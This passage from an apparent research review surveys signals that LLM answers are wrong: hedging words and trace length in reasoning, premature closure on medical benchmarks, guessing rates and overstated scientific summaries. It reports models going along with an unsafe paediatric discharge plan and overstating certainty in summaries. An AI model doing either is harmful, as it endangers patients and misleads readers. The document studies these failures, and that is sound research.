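where r is the size of the correlation, a is the model's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 0.65 and 0.59 on Omni-MATH, and 0.60 and 0.54 on the harder test. Real hedging rates don't follow bell curves exactly, but the results are in the same region as the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for final answers.

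Searching the traces for particular words predicted errors better than asking the models how confident they were. One rule marked an answer wrong if its trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on the harder test, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a cutoff on the models' stated confidence. However, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose the words using results from both tests, so the rule may do worse on new questions.

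### Explanations of classroom labels

A trained classifier can use many more words than a fixed rule. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, built one for a task in education research. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro read transcripts of school mathematics lessons and labelled what teachers were doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasons. The prompt asked for a concise explanation with each label, and the models' labels were checked against those of trained educators. Because these explanations briefly justify a label rather than work towards it, they are only indirect evidence about reasoning traces.

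The researchers turned each of 30,300 explanations into a list of word weights. A word's weight rises with how often it appears in that explanation and falls with how many other explanations contain it. They trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the explanations and tested them on the remaining 6,110. According to the published version, no transcript contributed to both sets. The best classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 100 decision trees, was 81.1% accurate, with a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.830.

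In the results section, recall means the share of correct labels that the classifier accepted. On that reading, the published figures imply that about 46% of the labels were wrong and that the classifier caught about 76% of those. Accepting every label would have given 54% accuracy.

Much of this success came from words about teaching. In explanations of the "restating" label, "verbatim" and "exactly" were associated with correct labels, and "clarify" and "rephrase" with wrong ones. One explanation of a wrong label describes the teacher as repeating part of what a student said but "changing the words", which is a reason not to call it restating. The classifier could therefore detect conflicts between a label and the evidence given for it, even when the tone was confident. The researchers removed common words before training. Some standard lists of these words include "could" and "might",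 so the classifier may never have seen certain hedges.

In a separate word count, Ahtisham and colleagues found that wrong explanations were five times more likely to use tentative words such as "might" and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". The researchers suggest that a model without a clear argument describes its own thinking instead. Words such as "because" and "therefore" were rare in both kinds of explanation, but more common in correct ones (0.18 per 100 words, against 0.12 in wrong ones).

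Some of the paper's examples don't fit this account. In the example meant to show uncertainty, the teacher is clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The "might" is part of the idea the teacher is discussing and doesn't express doubt about the label. In another example, "thinking" refers to the students' thinking. Simple word counts can't distinguish these uses from a model's doubts about its own answer.

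F1 scores also differed by model and label. The classifier scored above 0.85 on labels from o3 and GPT-5 but 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Even a classifier trained only on the label for getting students to respond to each other's ideas scored just 0.46.

### Do the words cause the confidence?

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied which words are associated with a model's internal confidence. They gave seven open models 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" after each piece of reasoning, and measured the probability the model gave its chosen answer. They used regression to estimate how that probability varied with sequences of one to five words.

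In a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, "really stuck" and "perhaps" were associated with lower confidence, as one would expect. Unexpectedly, "options hmm" and "option perhaps answer" were associated with higher confidence. (The sequences leave out common words.) "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" were also associated with lower confidence, presumably because of the problems they come from.

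To test whether the phrases most strongly linked to high confidence had any effect, the researchers told the models to avoid them in one test and to use them in another. They also repeated the first test without telling the models that such phrases made them overconfident. The table shows the calibration errors.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid phrases | Avoid phrases, overconfidence not mentioned | Use phrases |
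|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.312 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.404 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.209 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.196 | 0.132 |

If the phrases caused overconfidence, avoiding them should reduce the error and using them should increase it. Avoiding them did reduce it in six of the seven models. But using them also reduced it in five, although the paper says that using them made the models more overconfident.

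The instructions changed more than vocabulary. For Nemotron and Qwen2.5, most of the improvement disappeared when the prompt didn't mention overconfidence. The prompt to use the phrases also told models to be confident and decisive, but it apparently made Phi-4 mini less confident as well as less accurate. The model's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 24.5%, about the level of guessing. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so with a calibration error of 13.2 points, its average confidence was at most 37.7%. Its average confidence had been above 66% before, because it was overconfident then.

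A more direct test made the phrases less likely while the model was writing, instead of relying on instructions. A mild penalty reduced calibration error in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases didn't reliably help, and it sharply reduced some models' accuracy. As a control, Ozaki and colleagues suppressed random phrases, which made calibration worse in all seven models. Particular phrases therefore seem to affect confidence in some models, but these tests don't establish that the phrases are a major cause of overconfidence. The method also failed on Llama 3.3 70B, whose calibration error rose from 0.121 to 0.146 when its phrases were suppressed.

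The same word sequences were much worse at predicting whether the answer was right. In most cases the AUROC was exactly 0.50, which suggests that the regression detected no usable pattern. The best result among the seven models was 0.77, for single words in gpt-oss-20b's traces. These results don't rule out the link to accuracy that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found, since the models, questions and methods all differed.

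Suppressing words can remove a useful warning even if it improves calibration, because a model that has learned not to write "stuck" may get stuck just as often. Training against the content of traces carries the same risk.

### Trace length as a rival signal

A longer trace may also indicate a wrong answer. On Omni-MATH, each additional 1,000 words was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.2 for DeepSeek-R1. On Humanity's Last Exam, trace length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

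Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the length of reasoning traces as a predictor of error in eight open models. Length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, far better than the figures for hedging in final answers. On multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was only between 0.521 and 0.798. Althoubi attributes the difference to answer format, since length varies widely with difficulty in open-ended mathematics and much less in multiple choice. Length also transferred poorly, with its AUROC falling by between 0.079 and 0.220 when the test moved from one set of mathematics problems to other benchmarks.

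The pattern also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in a mid-length group and was 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right in its longest group, a few points below its best. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found slightly better results with longer traces on a different task, identifying causal relationships in real texts. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest.

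One reason trace length can fail to predict errors on a very hard test is that nearly every answer is wrong. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference to accuracy on easy questions, where accuracy was high throughout, or on the hardest ones, where it was low throughout. On questions that a model could sometimes solve, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models' understanding of what other people believe, found that errors clustered among very long responses most clearly on the hardest of three benchmarks. Both results could hold, because the hardest of three benchmarks may still contain many questions that a model sometimes gets right.

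Length can also make hedging look more informative than it is, because a longer trace has room for more hedges. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's mathematics traces, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi subtracted the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by trace length instead gave 0.611.

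Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured hedging as a share of sentences, which partly controls for trace length, but their search for individual words did not control for it. A long trace is more likely to contain "guess", and on Omni-MATH long traces were also more likely to end in a wrong answer. Length can't fully explain the link between these words and errors, though. The same words were associated with errors on the harder test, where length had no clear link to accuracy, and adding length to their word-based classifier made its predictions worse.

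### Whether difficulty explains both

Hard questions may lead to longer traces, more hedging and more wrong answers, even if none of these causes another. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that the doubt words they studied may simply be more common on harder problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that proposing hypotheses took up a larger share of models' traces as problems became harder and traces longer.

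Comparing several attempts at the same question holds its difficulty constant. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared ten attempts by each of two small models at 150 mathematics problems, leaving out problems where all attempts were right or all were wrong. Wrong attempts were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for one model and 5,910 tokens longer for the other. Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain why longer traces are more often wrong on these problems.

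Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared different models' attempts at the same question. Failed attempts had longer traces on visual puzzles and on a test of intuitive reasoning. People, by contrast, spent longer on successful attempts at the visual puzzles. The results were unclear for relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors. Correct traces were longer when Wang analysed the models alone, but wrong ones were longer when the analysis included human data.

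Wang also found that wrong traces on the visual puzzles still had 0.43 more hedging markers, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters after controlling for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. On relational reasoning, wrong traces stood out for repetition instead. Hedging can therefore help predict errors beyond what length and difficulty predict, at least on one task. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so this doesn't show that hedging can distinguish a model's good attempts at the same puzzle from its bad ones.

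Even if "stuck" only marks hard questions, it can help someone decide which of 1,000 answers to check. But in that case it can't identify the good attempts at a single question, and neither can a confidence estimate made before reasoning. Length has a further limitation. *U-Space* (2026) found that right and wrong traces overlap so much in length that it considers length useful across many answers but insufficient for judging any one of them.

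## Answering before there is enough information

A model can write a long reasoning trace and still lack a fact that it could have asked for. If someone asks "What dose should I give my daughter?" without giving her weight, the model can't work out her weight by reasoning. A model that names a dose anyway is wrong to answer, however carefully it words the reply.

### A term from diagnostic error

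Researchers studied premature closure in doctors long before they looked for it in LLMs. Handler and colleagues cite medical papers on it, including a 2011 case report on a torn aorta and a 2017 study of what predicts whether people avoid the error. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) adapts its definitions from Croskerry's dual-process model of diagnosis, in which doctors first recognize a pattern quickly and then, if they notice that the first impression isn't enough, test it more slowly. Premature closure is related to search satisficing (ending the search after finding one plausible explanation) and anchoring (holding on to a first impression despite contrary evidence). A doctor who blames chest pain on indigestion without ordering a heart trace has closed too soon. Continuing to blame indigestion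 after an abnormal trace would be anchoring.

Lack of knowledge is a different problem from premature closure. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will miss it even with every test result available, while a doctor who knows which test would confirm the diagnosis can still settle on an answer without ordering it. The two problems are hard to separate in practice because knowing what to ask is part of medical knowledge.

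*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in a diagnosis from its choice to answer, ask, abstain or refer the patient. A model may express low confidence and still answer because it is biased towards responding, so answering too early does not always indicate overconfidence.

Some simple arithmetic shows why confidence alone can't settle whether an answer is premature. Count a right answer as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of L, and the trouble of asking as c. If p is the chance of being right now and q is the chance after asking, then asking first is better when

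(q − p)(1 + L) > c.

Suppose a model is 90% sure of a child's dose, knowing the child's weight would make it 99% sure, and a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. Asking for the weight improves the expected outcome by 0.09 × 21 = 1.89 times the benefit of a right answer, so the model should ask unless the burden of asking is greater than that. Now suppose the model is 40% sure who wrote an unsigned letter and no further evidence exists. Asking can't make it any surer, so answering "possibly the brother" isn't premature, although declining to answer might still be better if a wrong name could hurt someone.

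Waiting for more information can also be harmful. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis may start antibiotics before the test results arrive, and change the treatment when they do. A model can reasonably give a provisional answer too. If a driver's car won't start, it might give a possible cause and a way to check it: "It may be the battery. Does the engine turn over normally? If so, the battery is probably fine."

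### How often five models answered too soon

Handler and colleagues tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026. Newer models have since replaced them. The tests used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set and shuffled the questions together. The prompt allowed the models to abstain, so the right response to a question with no correct option was to choose nothing.

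The researchers also used 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physicians' grading criteria. Of these, 181 lacked context but seemed low-risk, 180 lacked context and might be urgent, 250 had enough context to answer, and 250 called for a hedge or a clarifying question. In addition to these, they used 191 adversarial queries that physicians had written to push models into unsafe answers.

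The table shows how often each model closed prematurely, as a percentage. The figure after each arrow is the rate with a safety prompt.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, no right option | 64 → 42 | 81 → 65 | 55 → 48 | 75 → 29 | 78 → 53 |
| AfriMed-QA, no right option | 68 → 47 | 82 → 66 | 53 → 45 | 73 → 34 | 74 → 48 |
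| HealthBench | 21 → 16 | 25 → 19 | 34 → 28 | 24 → 16 | 45 → 38 |
| Adversarial | 74 → 54 | 59 → 51 | 77 → 62 | 90 → 76 | 91 → 82 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to choose an option when none was right and the least likely to go along with an adversarial query, so premature closure doesn't look like a single trait that one test could measure.

Removing the right option from a multiple-choice question is an odd test of answering with too little information, because the patient's history is as complete as before. A model might work out the correct diagnosis, not find it in the list and pick the closest option. The multiple-choice format itself encourages models to choose an option rather than abstain. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) asked models unanswerable questions about pictures, such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. On pictures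 of fictional and mythical figures, GPT-4.1 abstained 14% of the time with four answer options and 79% of the time with none. For GPT-4o, the figures were 57% and 89%.

The HealthBench questions are closer to what a patient might type. When a question lacked context but seemed low-risk, the models answered prematurely between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of the time. When a question lacked context and might be urgent, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to explicit signs of danger but not to missing information alone.

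That may be right, but the two groups of questions had different criteria for passing. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered without seeking clarification. It failed an urgent one if it gave advice without appropriate escalation, such as sending the person to emergency care, so a response of "go to hospital now" would pass without any clarifying questions. Some of the gap between the averages of 81% and 19% could therefore come from the scoring, but we can't tell how much from the study.

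One low-risk case concerned a patient with recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3's response gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before recommending follow-up care. With the safety prompt, its response covered causes briefly, put an examination first and included when to seek emergency help. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

The adversarial queries test more than how models handle missing information. One query described a five-year-old with fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and several classic signs of appendicitis, and told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with and without the safety prompt. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the risk but went along with the plan, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The query contained enough information to reject the plan, so the models that accepted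 it failed more by following the instruction than by answering too early.

### What the safety prompt changed

On the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt required models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate of choosing an option when none was right fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it became too cautious and answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions.

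The open-ended version had less effect, reducing premature closure by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 on the adversarial queries. Every model still failed on most of the adversarial queries. The models showed little sign of excess caution, asking for clarification or escalating on 3.5% of the questions that gave enough context, with or without the prompt.

The wording of the prompts may partly explain why the effect was small. The ordinary prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which discourages questions. The safety prompt told models to express uncertainty when they lacked enough information, but it didn't tell them to ask for the missing information, even though the scoring of low-risk questions required them to ask.

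GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the models under test, graded the open-ended answers, and no clinician did. The published rates come from GPT-5.4's grading, which gave GPT-5.4 itself the lowest rate on HealthBench. The two judges agreed fairly well about premature closure (a kappa of 0.685), but two models can overlook the same problems, as the human raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues did.

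These results show how often models answer when they shouldn't, but not whether answering too soon predicts error elsewhere. When no option is right, every choice is wrong by construction, whether the model hedged, listed alternatives or sounded certain. The HealthBench criteria can reward asking or escalating, so those scores partly measure the behaviour itself and can't independently test whether it predicts error. On the multiple-choice questions, models were also told to give a confidence figure between 0 and 1. Comparing those figures on intact and altered questions would have shown whether models chose an option even while reporting lower confidence, but the paper doesn't report them.

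### Models that must ask for their own evidence

To test whether early commitment predicts error, researchers need cases in which an early answer could be right. Braitsch and colleagues gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer. A model started with the patient's complaint and basic readings, and could request one item at a time, such as a scan or a biopsy, before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The three rounds of each case were an outpatient visit, hospital tests, and a final round when genetic results became available. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%.

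Models that obtained more of the available data scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69, which in a linear fit accounts for about 48% of the variation in scores between models. Because this correlation compares different models, it doesn't show that a given model is more likely to be wrong when it makes a diagnosis on less data. A stronger model may both request more tests and interpret them better. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge, but their experiment never gave models the complete file, so it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from not asking.

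The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the third. Several asked for only one or two items before answering, so they never saw genetic results relevant to the choice of treatment.

Over the same rounds, the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7% to 41.6%, and the share of completely wrong ones also fell, from 17.0% to 11.6%. The last round required the exact subtype of the disease, and many models named the right disease but not its subtype. This is a milder failure than naming the wrong disease, although treatment can depend on the subtype.

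Early errors often persisted. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that weren't fully correct, 212 (66%) were still not fully correct in the last round. However, of the 307 that were fully correct at first, 156 (51%) no longer were by the last round. The last diagnosis was therefore fully correct 49% of the time when the first one was, and 34% of the time when it wasn't. The models differed greatly in how often they corrected early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

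Most of this would not have been apparent from the reasoning traces alone. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 traces from 17 models, rated 91% as high-quality reasoning, and found errors such as search satisficing, premature closure or anchoring in 8.8%. A well-argued trace can make a diagnosis look complete even when the log of requests shows that the model never ordered certain tests.

### When the first answer comes

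Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared models given complete information with models given the same information gradually. They split ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", which can't be answered until later turns reveal that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting.

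"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions across six kinds of task. Scores fell by an average of 39% when models received each instruction in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions to split them caused little of the drop.

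On four of the six tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn. The timing of the first attempt varied enough to study only in programming and arithmetic. For those two tasks, Laban and Hayashi grouped conversations by how far into the conversation the model first attempted an answer. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| First attempt | All 15 models | GPT-4.1 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
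|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% of the conversation | 30.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 | 52.7 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 53.5 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 66.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first fifth, though four of them, including DeepSeek-R1, didn't improve at every step. The size of the gap is surprising because an early attempt carried no direct penalty. The model could try again after each new piece of information, and the conversation ended as soon as it got the answer right.

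Laban and Hayashi suggest that models build on assumptions from their early attempts and don't discard those assumptions when new information contradicts them. Consistent with this, final answers in four of the tasks were 20% to 300% longer when the instruction was given in pieces over a conversation than when it was given all at once. Even fully correct programs were 27% longer.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers sorted the conversations afterwards and didn't assign some models to wait. The table combines programming and arithmetic problems, so if a model tends to attempt the harder kind sooner, answering early will look harmful even if it isn't. The stopping rule could also matter, because a correct answer ends the conversation. If the percentages refer to turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt will always fall in the last fifth.

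A separate test comes closer to showing cause. After a piecemeal conversation, the simulated user restated everything in one final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message at the start. Something in the earlier conversation still lowered its score by about 14 points, even though the final message contained all the facts. The model's own early answers are a likely cause, although the test can't separate them from other effects of a long conversation.

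### Committing again and again

A model can also commit to a diagnosis in its reasoning trace and keep writing. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 4 31B further on maternal and child health, then gave it 434 cases with a limit of 3,000 reasoning tokens. It produced an acceptable answer within the limit in 340 cases. Software found an explicit choice of diagnosis, such as "Let's stick with vasa previa", in 75 of the other 94 traces, which were unfinished.

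The model explicitly chose the same diagnosis at least twice near the end of 35 of the 75 unfinished traces (47%), compared with 15 of the 340 finished ones (4%). Repeating only the name of the diagnosis did not help distinguish the two groups, because the model did this near the end of almost every trace.

Repeated commitment here predicts that the model will fail to finish, not that its diagnosis will be wrong, although the two outcomes are connected. When the researchers made the model complete its 94 unfinished answers, the published totals imply that 54 were right (57%), compared with 285 of the 340 it had finished unaided (84%). The paper doesn't compare accuracy between traces with and without repeated commitments, so it's unclear whether repetition helps predict error beyond the fact that the model ran out of room.

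The study also tested how accuracy changed when the model's diagnosis was taken before it finished answering. It used 217 pairs of cases whose details pointed to different diagnoses, and a pair counted only if both diagnoses were right. Taking the diagnosis at the second commitment gave 122 correct pairs, taking it at the last commitment gave 129, and making the model complete its answer gave 138. In one case the model wrote "Let's go with Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis" but changed to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, when it had to finish. The grader accepted only osteosarcoma.

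### Guessing at facts

A plain factual question often leaves nothing to ask the user, so the alternative to guessing is to decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how models handle this choice with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model can keep the rate low by declining to answer instead of guessing.

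*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Rates differ more than tenfold among leading models released within months of each other, so a model can be highly capable without guessing often.

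These rates measure how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't get a question right, so they differ from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. At a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so 24 of its 84 answers are wrong (29%). At a rate of 4%, about 3% of its answers are wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. In tests by Saadat and colleagues, LLaVA 7B came close to declining everything when it wasn't given answer options, abstaining on about 97% of both answerable and unanswerable questions.

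Like the questions with no right option, the rate can't show how often a guess is wrong, because it leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct answers. It also includes errors that weren't guesses in the ordinary sense, such as a false date the model would repeat every time.

### Signs a reader can look for

An answer may have come too soon if it lacks a clarifying question, a stated assumption, an alternative explanation or a test that could prove its explanation wrong. For example, the answer "Replace the battery" lacks all four.

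The best evidence about clarifying questions comes from conversations that Laban and Hayashi simulated, in which models that delayed answering scored higher. But the comparison doesn't separate asking a clarifying question from discussing the problem or otherwise putting off an answer. Most complete prompts don't need a clarifying question, so the lack of one counts against an answer only when the reader notices that the prompt is missing something.

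Unstated assumptions are too common to be very useful as a warning of error. Sadi and colleagues found 27 answers that stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. Even if all 27 had been correct, treating the other answers as risky would have given an AUROC of only about 0.56.

None of these studies reports whether answers with a single explanation are wrong more often than answers with several. Braitsch and colleagues found that listing and weighing alternative diagnoses was the weakest skill of all 32 models, at 43.6% on average, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. These averages show a common weakness, but they don't help a reader decide which diagnoses to distrust. An answer can also give a detailed list of causes and still count as premature closure, as Grok 3's did for the patient with tremors.

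Failing to request a test that could have overturned the diagnosis is the sign closest to premature closure in medicine, but the evidence that it predicts error is indirect. Braitsch and colleagues counted how much of the available data each model requested, without separating out such tests. A better study would single them out and compare the same model's diagnoses with and without them.

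## Open or uncertain findings presented as settled

A model can have all the relevant evidence and still present a finding as more certain than it is. If a paper concludes that a drug "may" help and a summary says that it does, the summary has left out the uncertainty, which is part of the finding. This is settled framing, which also includes subtler changes than dropping "may".

### Four changes to one sentence

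Suppose a drug trial report contains this sentence: "In our 60 patients, those who took more of the tablets slept longer, so the drug may improve sleep, though an earlier trial found no benefit." A rewrite can make the finding sound settled in at least four ways.

| Change | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Removing the hedge | "In our 60 patients, those who took more of the tablets slept longer, so the drug improves sleep, though an earlier trial found no benefit." |
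| Turning one sample into a general truth | "Patients who take more of the tablets sleep longer, so the drug may improve sleep, though an earlier trial found no benefit." |
| Turning a correlation into a cause | "In our 60 patients, taking more of the tablets lengthened sleep, though an earlier trial found no benefit." |
| Giving a disputed question one answer | "In our 60 patients, those who took more of the tablets slept longer, so the drug may improve sleep." |

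The third version is unjustified because patients who remember their tablets may also keep regular bedtimes. The fourth still contains "may", so a search for missing hedges wouldn't catch it. None of the four contains a certainty word. The sentence "The drug improves sleep" makes all four changes.

### Summaries that go further than the paper

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Most of the summaries covered 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summaries covered full medical articles.

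Two coders checked each text's conclusions for three features: *generics* (statements about a whole category with no quantity such as "many" or "75%"), results stated in the present tense, and recommendations for action. A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it had any of these features and the original had none. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two (kappas of 0.79 to 0.95).

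In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

Only 20% of the original medical abstracts had generalized conclusions. The table shows the percentage of summaries that had them when the model was given a simple request and when it was told not to introduce inaccuracies.

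| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model tested except Claude. Overall, it multiplied the odds by 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they didn't test that explanation.

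The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 40% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, this odds ratio would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is about twice as many, not five times. The models differed greatly, and the study's regression implies odds ratios from about 2 for one set of GPT-4 Turbo summaries to about 29 for DeepSeek.

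The study measured faithfulness to the source and didn't judge whether the conclusions were justified. Its definition is also broad, since changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as generalizing. By the same definition, 88 of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals were generalized before any model summarized them.

### What readers take from a generic sentence

A generic need not mean "all". People accept "Lions have manes" although lionesses don't have them, and they reject "Lions are male" although more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, start from a formula that an earlier study fitted to people's ratings of statements such as "Ducks lay eggs":

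A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC,

where A is how acceptable people find the statement, from −3 to +3. P is how likely they think a member of the category is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that category rather than to similar ones, from −3 to +3. If only 10% of members have a property but it is distinctive (C = 2), the formula gives 0.71, which is on the accepting side. If the property is equally rare and not distinctive (C = −2), the result falls below the bottom of the scale. Abassy and colleagues found that twelve LLMs weighed the two factors much as people do, though less clearly.

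A careful writer might use "The drug improves sleep" to mean that it helps some patients, but readers may not take it that way. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

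Across all groups, generics seemed to apply more widely than past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) or hedged ones (by 0.30). Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher. The public or a model can therefore read a generic more broadly than the researcher who wrote it intended.

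These differences are modest, and they don't show that anyone reads generics as strictly universal. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions didn't fully separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the reader believes the finding applies. Still, when asked how to report a single study's result, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the plain "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek, like the people, mostly preferred "This study suggests".

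### From correlation to cause

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI. Each scenario contained a correlation that couldn't establish a cause, for example because there was no control group. Some prompts asked for academic scrutiny and others for practical advice. A response counted as cautious only if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, named a specific problem with it and proposed a further check.

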